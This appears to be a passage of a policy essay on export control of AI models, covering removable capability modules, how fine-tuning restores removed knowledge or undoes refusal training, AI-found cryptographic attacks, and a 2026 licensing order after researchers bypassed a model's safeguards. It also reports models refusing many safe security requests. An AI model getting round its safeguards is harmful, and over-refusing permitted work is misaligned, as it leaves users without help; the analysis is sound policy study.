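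*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes models with 50 million to 5 billion weights that contain several removable modules. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. With a module switched off, a model predicted text in that field about as poorly as a model that had never seen the data. Switching the module back on restored the ability. A developer could in principle export the core model and keep the virology module at home.

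This is about as close as AI research comes to the phone in the car. But a phone removed from the car still makes calls, while a virology module can't write a sentence alone, because each of these modules only adds its output to that of a core network that is always running. Under a.4, an official has to classify the built-in part "as a standalone item", and the module has no function by itself. A similar rule for AI would have to consider what the module adds to the core.

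### How quickly removed knowledge returns

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, or fine-tune it. Removing a hazardous capability therefore matters for export control only if the removal lasts through fine-tuning. Researchers usually test this by having an attacker fine-tune the model on text about the missing subject and measuring how much text the model needs to match an unfiltered one.

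In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning slower. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Like Shilov and colleagues, they compared their method with plain filtering and with RMU, a common "unlearning" method that developers apply after the main training. The table gives the number of tokens on the missing subject that the attacker needed.

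| Method of removal | Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million weights | Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1.03 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering alone | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
| The researchers' own method | 92 million | 2.09 million |

Both new methods lasted much longer than unlearning. RMU does slightly better than filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's column because they applied it to a model that they had already filtered. Undoing filtering took more than 800 times as much text in one study as in the other. The studies used different models and texts, and Glarou and Jaggi gave their attacker whichever training settings worked fastest. Comparisons within a study are informative, but the raw totals are a poor guide to how long a safeguard would last against a real attacker.

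An attacker would also need little data in total. Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on roughly 20 billion tokens, and an attacker could bring its medical text prediction back to normal with about 0.01 percent of that amount.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest attack, training their filtered models for another 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They report that these models resisted it more than ten times better than models with earlier safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues treat the same attack as enough to restore the lost performance, and estimate that it would cost about $50 in computing. In their own experiments, restoring the largest protein model's performance cost at most about $80.

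Computing power is therefore not much of an obstacle, but obtaining suitable text may be a larger one. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biology documents in their attack came from a project that cost over $200,000, although that sum also paid for test questions and material on other subjects. They expect a collection of truly dangerous documents to be harder to assemble. Someone who could assemble one would already know a good deal about the subject, and so would presumably gain less from the model. But an attacker who obtained such a collection from someone else would need only modest skill and a small budget.

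### Why cybersecurity is harder to separate than biology

Much of what a model knows about virology comes from specialist text, which a developer can at least try to identify, but the source of its skill at attacking computers is less obvious. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit software flaws. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Leaving hacking manuals out of the training data would probably not have prevented the model from gaining this ability.

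A programmer who repairs a flaw has to find it, work out what triggers it, and confirm that the repair stops it. An attacker also has to find the flaw and trigger it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026) divides 430 tasks, all based on known flaws, into three successive phases: analysis, proof of concept, and exploit. In one example, the analysis explains a mistake in how the programming language PHP handles errors, the proof of concept shows that the flaw is real by making PHP crash, and the exploit gives an attacker remote control of a server.

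Defenders and attackers both want proofs of concept, whereas analysis is mostly defensive and exploits are mostly offensive. Three security experts graded proofs of concept on a four-level scale by how much of an attacker's work each would do. Working proofs of concept from the highest level helped one model produce exploits for 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15 without them. But two experts grading the same proof of concept disagreed about 18 percent of the time on whether it was safe or risky.

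There is some evidence that a model can be useful for repairing vulnerabilities while being nearly useless for completing an attack. Anthropic described its earlier model Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Carlini and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181. But Anthropic does not seem to have created the gap between repair and attack deliberately, and it closed in Mythos Preview with general improvements in programming ability.

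Roland and colleagues also built a removable module for cybersecurity. They trained it on research papers and judged it by how well the model predicted such papers, while ordinary computer code stayed in the core. Their experiment shows that a developer can remove knowledge of the cybersecurity literature, but it does not show that a developer can remove the ability to find a flaw in a program. They warn that when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, clean separation "may be impossible regardless of method".

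The two fields differ only in degree. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) lists virology alongside cybersecurity as a field in which harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning, so training a model to forget one can damage the other. Designing a vaccine and making a virus spread more easily draw on some of the same knowledge. The successful experiments in biology also used small models and harmless substitutes such as medicine. Their results are encouraging about limiting which facts a model knows, but they reveal much less about a large model that can work out something it never read.

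The hazardous capability doesn't fit the supporting-function condition well in either field. If a developer can delete a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses without harming its ordinary work, that work doesn't depend on the knowledge. The knowledge is more like the phone in the car than the vending machine's message about soda, and a government might well want to control it separately. Skill at finding software flaws does support a main function, because programmers need it, but it isn't limited to supporting that function, because the user decides whose software the model examines.

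### Removing a capability and blocking its use

A developer can leave a capability in a model and restrict it with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, screening requests and answers with separate programs, or checking who the customers are. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted.

Blocking a model's knowledge can look just like removing it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with "circuit breaking", a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of a dangerous subject. The two worked about equally well under ordinary questioning, so an official who only asked the models questions would have had trouble telling them apart. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no dangerous biology added. The filtered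 models still lacked the biology knowledge, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, evidently because the knowledge had been in the weights all along.

A buyer who has the weights can run them without the screening programs. Refusal training is part of the weights, but Maiwald and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training can undo it at negligible cost. Safeguards therefore do not reliably limit the capability once the weights are exported.

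A developer could object that BIS does not require anyone else to remove a capability. The child's learning laptop is not controlled because it is restricted to one website, and BIS does not mention any test of whether a determined owner could get around that restriction. A model that refuses to discuss weapons might seem to deserve the same treatment.

The difference is probably in what someone gains by breaking the restriction. Unlocking the laptop gives a person secure web access, which any cheap phone also provides, while stripping the safeguards from a capable model may give them help that is hard to find elsewhere. BIS has not said this, but it would explain why a weak restriction is enough for a laptop.

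The wording of 5A002.a offers the developer a better precedent. As the Export Law Blog quoted it in 2017, the entry covers encryption that is usable without "cryptographic activation" or that someone has already activated. Encryption that needs activation therefore appears to fall outside the entry until someone activates it. The same reasoning could exclude a dormant capability in a model, if the buyer could not unlock it alone. A developer could meet that condition by never shipping the virology module, at least until someone retrained the core, but not by training the model to refuse.

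Safeguards have a stronger claim when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the customer never receives the weights and can't switch the screening off. In cybersecurity, though, the screening has to separate requests that differ very little. Saebo and colleagues tested seven models whose weights are not public. Five refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28 and 62 percent of the safe ones. The other two helped with some of the risky requests and were poor at distinguishing them from safe ones. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face found that leading models refused to help with essential defensive work while it was responding to a break-in, and it switched to models it could run itself. A service that refuses this much limits the hazard partly by giving up some of its main function.

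For exported weights, then, only removing the hazardous capability could support a reasonable claim to the exclusion. Removal would also make the supporting-function condition unnecessary, just as a refrigerator with no encryption never needed an exclusion from the encryption entries. The claim would depend on how hard anyone had tried to restore the capability. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering and circuit breaking separately and together, and none of the defenses they tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the relevant documents to read.

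## When a capability nobody listed becomes the reason for control

Developers can remove a hazardous capability, and governments can list it, only after someone has noticed it. In 2026, general-purpose models turned out to be good at codebreaking, a skill that the EAR associates with purpose-built tools. That June, the US Commerce Department required a license for two AI models after a report about their ability to find software flaws. It did not use any entry on the control list to do this.

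### How the EAR defines a codebreaking item

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls codebreaking tools "cryptanalytic items" and defines them separately for each form that an item can take:

- Equipment counts if somebody designed or modified it to perform cryptanalytic functions.
- Software counts if it performs those functions or has the characteristics of such equipment.
- Technology counts if it is for developing, producing or using such equipment or software.

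Cryptanalytic functions, which defeat encryption, can include analyzing a cryptographic system or only its inputs and outputs. Functions specially designed to protect against viruses and intruders, and limited to that purpose, do not count.

Whether equipment counts as codebreaking equipment depends on what it was designed to do. Ordinary graphics chips don't count, even if a buyer uses them to guess passwords, but a machine built from the same chips for guessing passwords probably would. The wording for software focuses more on what the program does, so a password-guessing program would presumably count on either machine. Design still matters for software, because BIS describes cryptanalytic functions as those "designed to" defeat cryptography.

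### What the models found

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its model Mythos Preview had developed with little human help. The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who it is communicating with. The US standards agency NIST was considering HAWK as a defense against future quantum computers, and the scheme had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited. For a small version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

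The second attack was on AES, a very widely used cipher, weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but nobody could carry it out because it assumes that the attacker can have 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted. Each result cost roughly $100,000, and neither affected any system in use.

The security of RSA, an older encryption method, depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its two prime factors. In *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, Gudipati (2026) reports that Eric Lu factored the challenge number RSA-260 on September 3, breaking a record from February 2020. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a slightly larger number, RSA-896. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), AI coding agents helped with both factorizations by adapting existing open-source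 software to run on graphics chips.

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

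On December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced the most serious findings in a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said that researchers at each of them, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

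### Whether anyone designed the models to do this

Under the EAR's definition, the models' outputs are the easiest things to classify. The demonstration code for the HAWK attack recovers keys, so it performs a cryptanalytic function, though Anthropic published the code, which may have taken it outside the regulations. The unpublished methods behind the December statement look like technology for developing codebreaking software, and sending them to a colleague abroad could well require a license. The factoring software is less certain because factoring is also ordinary mathematics, but someone had modified the software for a task whose best-known use is breaking RSA.

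The models themselves are harder to classify. If "designed" refers to what the developer was trying to make, a general-purpose model is not a cryptanalytic item. Anthropic mentions no special training for the HAWK and AES work, and a similar ability to find software flaws had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Sage, a mathematics program that Mythos Preview used in the HAWK work, helped to break a signature scheme, but BIS would presumably not call it a codebreaking tool.

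A stricter official could argue more strongly for control under the software branch, because it covers software "performing" cryptanalytic functions. Mythos Preview analyzed a cryptographic system and worked out how to recover its keys, while Sage only did the calculations it was given. On this reading, the model counts because of what it did, but the official would still have to accept that inventing an attack is a function "designed to" defeat cryptography even though nobody designed the model for it.

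Some kinds of adaptation for the task could change the answer. If a company trained a model further on codebreaking problems and sold the result for that purpose, it would clearly have modified the model. Anthropic's researchers did much less. For HAWK, they used a general system for coordinating several AI agents, and the human operator, who was not an expert in lattice cryptography, mostly gave advice on managing the project.

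For AES, a researcher built a scaffold, software that lets a model form ideas and test them by experiment over many steps. The model at first treated the problem as impossible. After the researcher sent one message saying that models tend to give up on the problem, Claude rewrote the scaffold to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three more substantive prompts, mainly telling Claude to aim for something worth publishing.

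The EAR defines "designed or modified" only for missile-related items, but that definition is a useful guide. It covers items whose development or modification gave them specified properties that make them fit for a particular application, even if they have other uses. A scaffold built to search for attacks on AES might qualify, together with the model running inside it. A prompt would not qualify, because it doesn't change the model's properties.

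But a license requirement on the scaffold would achieve very little. Suppose a company exports the weights of a model like Mythos Preview, and the buyer then builds a similar scaffold abroad. Nobody had modified anything for codebreaking at the time of export. A test based on design works best when adapting an item is the hard part. Turning a laptop into a codebreaking machine takes a program that contains someone's expertise, and the EAR can control that program. The buyer of the model needs money and persistence, but most of the expertise is already in the weights.

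Developers also know more about this capability than they did. Anthropic and OpenAI now test their models' codebreaking ability before release, and they are adding safeguards to stop the models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. A company that releases a model after measuring this ability cannot claim the ability was unexpected, although measuring an ability is different from designing a product for it.

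Skill at codebreaking also has good uses. Three of the four lattice papers strengthen confidence in some systems, and cipher designers rely on other people trying to break their ciphers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), thinks this is about the best time for AI to have become good at codebreaking, because the world is replacing its older public-key methods anyway. The EAR's exception for protective functions would not cover this work, because it is limited to functions that guard against threats such as viruses and intrusions.

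### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a license to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

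This was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public comment period. According to HSF Kramer, a law firm, BIS sent such letters to the chip company Nvidia about sales to China. No one had previously used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. It later explained the trigger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit a flaw.

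The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarizes the government's position from statements by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon and claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered it a narrow bypass that exposed minor flaws. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

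Commerce relaxed the requirement on June 26 after evaluating what it called "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex to a second letter, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of these organizations, including large companies and government agencies.

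The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new screening program that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped a larger number of harmless programming requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to powerful models for testing.

### The provisions cited and the objections to them

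Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, part of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets officials require a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement is close to a ban.

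The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Secretary control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The text on GovInfo expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

The most basic objection is that using a model remotely may not be an export. A person abroad who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend BIS's authority to remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

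The "deemed export" rule raises a related problem because it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt releases the model. Commerce could reply that competitors can train their own models on the answers (distillation), so access gradually transfers the model's abilities. The essay finds a close parallel in ordinary software, where giving a foreign person a finished program is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

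If these objections are right, the letter could properly cover little more than the weights, and would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein considers a broader theory, that a model's answers are controlled technology when they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory would fit the codebreaking results fairly well, because an attack method is easier to identify as controlled technology than the model that found it. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not specify any kind of answer.

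The geographic reach was also unusual. Section 744.22 concerns users tied to a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians. This is partly defensible because the section refers to the risk of diversion, and a user in a friendly country might pass the model's help along. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but considers a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented.

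Lawmakers also questioned the procedure. The 2018 law authorizes controls on technology that the government has identified through a process with a comment period. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed that process (*Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that "is informed" letters did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

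Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, asking the court to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 law. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit.

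The critics argued about whether there was an export, who the recipients were, and whether officials had followed the right steps, and none of these objections depended on what Fable 5 was for.

### Added risk or the mere presence of a capability

Under the added-risk theory, which Hoefer sees in Anthropic's defense, officials should control a model only if it gives an adversary significantly more than the adversary could get elsewhere, whereas under the capability theory a sensitive capability is enough reason to control it.

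In its defense, Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several weaker models could identify the flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the one demonstration of an attack, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If the government was worried about the help that the bypass provided, withdrawing Fable 5 kept almost none of that help from an adversary.

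But officials could accept the added-risk theory and still be worried. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. The company also expects someone to eventually find a universal bypass, one that would open up a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official might therefore care less about what Amazon's researchers obtained than about what the next group could. Anthropic answered that a universal bypass would take a great deal of resources to find and that its monitoring would catch attackers quickly. The disagreement was partly about how far to trust the safeguards, a question neither theory settles.

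The capability theory is simpler to apply because officials need to examine only one model. Its drawback is that it could cover nearly every leading model, since nearly all of them have some sensitive capability. Anthropic warned that the standard behind the letter would essentially stop all new releases if the government applied it to everyone. The government did not do that, and Rozenshtein notes reports that it had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that a capability alone is enough to justify control.

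The two provisions Lutnick cited fit different theories. Under the 2018 law, according to Justia's copy of the text, officials identifying an emerging technology must consider its development in foreign countries and whether controls would limit its spread, which are both matters of added risk. The test in Section 744.22(b) is only whether there is an unacceptable risk of the item reaching the wrong users, and the section doesn't mention alternatives. When members of Congress asked Kessler about the basis for the decision, he cited the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", which could fit either theory.

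Both theories would support some control of the codebreaking models of December, at least at first. The weaknesses had apparently escaped public notice, so a model that could find them would add a great deal to what an adversary already had. But two companies found weaknesses separately, and they warn in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. As other developers caught up, the case for control would weaken under the added-risk theory but not under the capability theory.

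Added risk is also hard to measure, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the expertise. In codebreaking, for example, some results are much harder to check than others. Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A subtle improvement like the AES result is much harder to check. Even when a computer can verify a proof, experts often have to check that it proves the right statement. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in an attack that the model had found in a week, so an official who had to decide within days of a release would often have to guess.

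Guessing too cautiously can lead to unnecessarily strict controls. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls push foreign buyers toward other suppliers, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to develop alternatives.

### What a primary-function exclusion would have changed

Suppose that in June 2026 the US list had included an entry for capable AI models, with an exclusion for models whose primary function was not sensitive. Fable 5 might well have qualified for the exclusion as a general assistant, if the drafters had not listed general assistance as sensitive. It would then have been EAR99, and Anthropic could have sent it to most buyers abroad without a license.

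Lutnick could have sent the same letter anyway, because the exclusion only removes items from list entries and he did not use one to control Fable 5. Section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. Its general prohibition also applies when an exporter knows that an item is intended "entirely or in part" for military intelligence, so a secondary use is enough.

The exclusion could have made the letter harder to justify. If BIS had based the exclusion on a finding of low risk, as it did with Note 4, Lutnick would have had to explain why one general-purpose model needed an emergency restriction three days after its release. The 2018 law requires that the technology be essential to national security, and that claim would have looked especially weak. But a new discovery about what the model could do might have been a sufficient explanation.

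The exclusion could also have separated the two models, even though their weights were essentially the same. Anthropic provided Mythos 5 to its partners for defensive cybersecurity, so an official might have said that its primary function was information security and kept it under control while releasing Fable 5. Instead, the government allowed Mythos 5 back first, for users it had vetted, and Fable 5 four days later. It seems to have cared more about who would use a model and how well the safeguards worked than about what the model was for.

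Whether Anthropic had published Fable 5 would have mattered more than the model's purpose, because most published software and technology is outside the EAR, and section 744.22 does not apply to it. If Anthropic had posted the model's weights online for anyone to download, it would have had a strong argument that the letter could not apply, and the letter would have been futile anyway. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the publication rule because so many people had access to the model. The argument is weaker for a model that people could use but not download.

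To prevent letters like Lutnick's, drafters would have to write the exclusion into the end-use rules as well, or place the excluded models outside the EAR altogether. Either choice would give developers more certainty, but it would also deprive the government of its fastest response when a model turns out to have an unlisted dangerous ability. The Wassenaar members usually change their lists only once a year, whereas Anthropic's model found the weakness in HAWK in 60 hours.

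A middle course might be to list new capabilities quickly but publicly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a license, instead of finding out by letter. Because 0Y521 is part of the control list, BIS could choose to include a primary-function exclusion in the control.

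## How AI rules draw the line by function, generality and computing power

To list AI models under 0Y521 or anywhere else, BIS would have to describe the models it meant. Lawmakers have so far described AI mainly by its purpose, by how many tasks it can perform, or by how much computing power was used to build it. The encryption exclusion takes the first approach, as do a few AI rules. But most of the rules below treat a wide range of uses as a reason to regulate a model, or at least not as a reason to exempt it.

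### The exemption for recommender systems

The closest US export law comes to an encryption-style exclusion for AI is in the BIS rule of November 2026, which also removed the entry for model weights. The rule is mostly about chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that Chinese companies unable to buy advanced American chips could still rent them in other countries' data centers, because BIS had long treated cloud computing as outside the EAR.

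The new rule applies the license requirement to the chips instead of the rental. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

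The requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as programs that choose which products an online shop displays. According to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (2026), a Japanese news report, BIS defines these as AI designed and used solely to rank, filter or recommend products or content, based on users' behavior and purchase histories. AI that generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, nor does any system that contains it, even one that also makes recommendations. The exemption is conditional on reporting to BIS.

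The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that recommender functions "do not pose the same national security threat". As with Note 4, the reasoning combines a harmless purpose with a finding of low risk.

The test is stricter than the encryption one. A product with minor functions could still qualify under Note 4, but a recommender system must do nothing but recommend. Suppose a shop's system ranks shoes and also writes a sentence describing each pair. The system would lose its exemption, even though writing the sentence is a small part of the job and supports the main one. A general-purpose model could not qualify even if the shop used it only to recommend shoes, because it generates text.

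Actual use also matters more than it does for encryption, because the exemption covers a use of computing power and ends when that use does. A Chinese retailer could rent several thousand chips in Japan to run its recommendations, but if it later trained a chatbot on them, the data center would need a license to continue. The exemption does not affect whether the retailer's finished recommender model could be exported.

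A rule that depends on use can be hard to apply, because a company that rents out chips may not be able to see what its customers run on them. A recommender system can also use the same hardware and much the same kind of neural network as a chatbot. BIS requires data centers to investigate who owns their customers, which is already difficult. Finding out whether a customer's software *only* recommends things is probably harder, so operators may have to rely largely on the customer's word.

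BIS's finding that recommender systems pose a low risk is also open to question, because BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI and a social media feed is an obvious way to spread it. BIS may have been comparing recommender systems with AI that can help design weapons or break into networks, which would make its conclusion easier to accept. It says only that recommender systems do not pose the same threat, so they may still pose some.

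Still, the exemption shows that a function test can distinguish online shops and social media companies from a laboratory training a frontier model. These companies can use enormous amounts of computing power, but for a commercial purpose that is easy to describe. A rule based only on the number of chips would treat them like the laboratory.

### Software for analyzing satellite images

Regulators can also use a function test to select a technology for control. In January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) required a license to export certain software for analyzing geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, to any destination except Canada. It placed the software under ECCN 0D521, the software branch of the 0Y521 holding category. According to Export Compliance Daily (2022), the bureau was concerned that the software could give the United States or foreign governments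 an important military or intelligence advantage.

The entry covered software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition program, to analyze geospatial images and point clouds (sets of measured points that represent a surface). The software also had to do all of the following:

1. Give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle, and examples of other things.
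2. Adjust the examples of the object for scale, color and rotation, so that they vary less.
3. Train the network to detect the object from both sets of examples.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

The law firm WSGR advised that the entry probably did not cover software missing any one of these features, but probably did cover separate programs that together met the description. Because the entry was so precise, a company could check its product against the list without guessing at the product's "obvious, or main" purpose, and most mapping software was plainly unaffected.

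The same precision left out other software that could do the same job. A program that trained another kind of neural network to find the same vehicles in the same photographs would not have met the description. Neither would a general-purpose model that could identify the vehicles in a photograph, since nobody had specially designed it to train a convolutional network. BIS would have excluded that model by describing one technique in detail, without considering whether the model was any less useful to a foreign army.

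The control appears to have lapsed, and the software has probably been EAR99 since 2023 unless BIS moved it to another ECCN. A 0Y521 classification lasts for a year, and BIS can extend it twice. BIS made the second extension in January 2022, and a further one would have required its undersecretary to find that the extension served national security or foreign policy. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulations checked in June 2026, still contains the entry but records no amendment after the one in January 2022. It gives January 6, 2023 as the date on which the software becomes EAR99 unless BIS reissues the classification or moves the software to another ECCN. The same table still lists an epoxy whose date passed in November 2016, so the entry's presence does not show that the control is in force.

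### Breadth as a trigger in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI on the European market, not exports, but it contains both kinds of test. Its rules for AI systems, which are finished applications, depend heavily on intended purpose. A system for screening job applicants can be "high-risk" and subject to strict requirements, while a system for sorting holiday photographs usually is not.

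The Act has something like the supporting-function condition. A system in one of its sensitive fields can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as converting job applications into a standard format. Here, too, the system must pose no significant risk. A system that profiles people is not exempt.

General-purpose models fit poorly into such a scheme because they have no single intended purpose. The Act covers them separately and regulates them because of their breadth. It defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many different products by other companies. The developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training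 material.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give two rough criteria for recognizing a general-purpose AI model. It took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. But a model that meets both criteria still falls outside the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples of models that are not general-purpose include ones built specifically to transcribe speech, play chess or simulate the weather.

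This resembles the line BIS draws between the child's learning laptop and an ordinary one. But BIS also has a list of sensitive functions, which the definition of a general-purpose model lacks. A model that only wrote malware might be too narrow to meet that definition, even though it would be far more worrying than a general chatbot. Other laws could deal with the malware model, but breadth alone is a bad test for identifying purpose-built tools.

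The better argument for regulating a model because it is general-purpose is that its developer cannot foresee every product other companies will make with it, and those companies cannot see how it was trained. A defect in the model can also end up in thousands of products. These are good reasons to require documentation from the developer, but weaker reasons to require an export license, because they apply equally to a model with no hazardous capability.

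The Act addresses danger through a further category, models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, despite passing the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This is about as close as the Act comes to the exemption that an AI developer would want from export controls. But the developer has to address the risk itself, and showing that most people use the model for ordinary tasks such as homework would not be enough.

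### Excluding dangerous uses in the instructions

In December 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a negotiating position on the AI Act that included an exemption based on what a provider said its product was for. The position would have applied many of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk ways. A provider could have avoided these requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information that came with the system.

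This wrote the "unintended" sense of "incidental" into a draft law. It had the advantage of putting responsibility on whoever ignored the instructions. A small company that released a translation system would not have had to meet the standards for hiring software merely because an employer might misuse the system to screen applicants.

Adding an exclusion to the instructions is easy and does not change what the model can do, so the Council attached conditions. The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and could not rely on it if there were sufficient reasons to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate steps to stop it.

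These conditions would have closed the loophole, but they might have left very little of the exemption for the most capable models. After publishing a misuse report of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI now issue, a company could hardly claim to have no reason to expect more of the same. The exemption would have been easiest to claim for developers who had never looked for misuse, which is an unfortunate thing to reward. (The Council was concerned with uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and not mainly with cyberattacks, but the same difficulty would arise in an export rule.)

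The final Act does not contain this exemption, but its supply-chain rules keep a small part of the idea. If one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to hand over technical documentation. It does not have to if it had clearly specified that nobody should convert the system in that way. The company that made the change must still meet the high-risk requirements.

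### Breadth and size together in California

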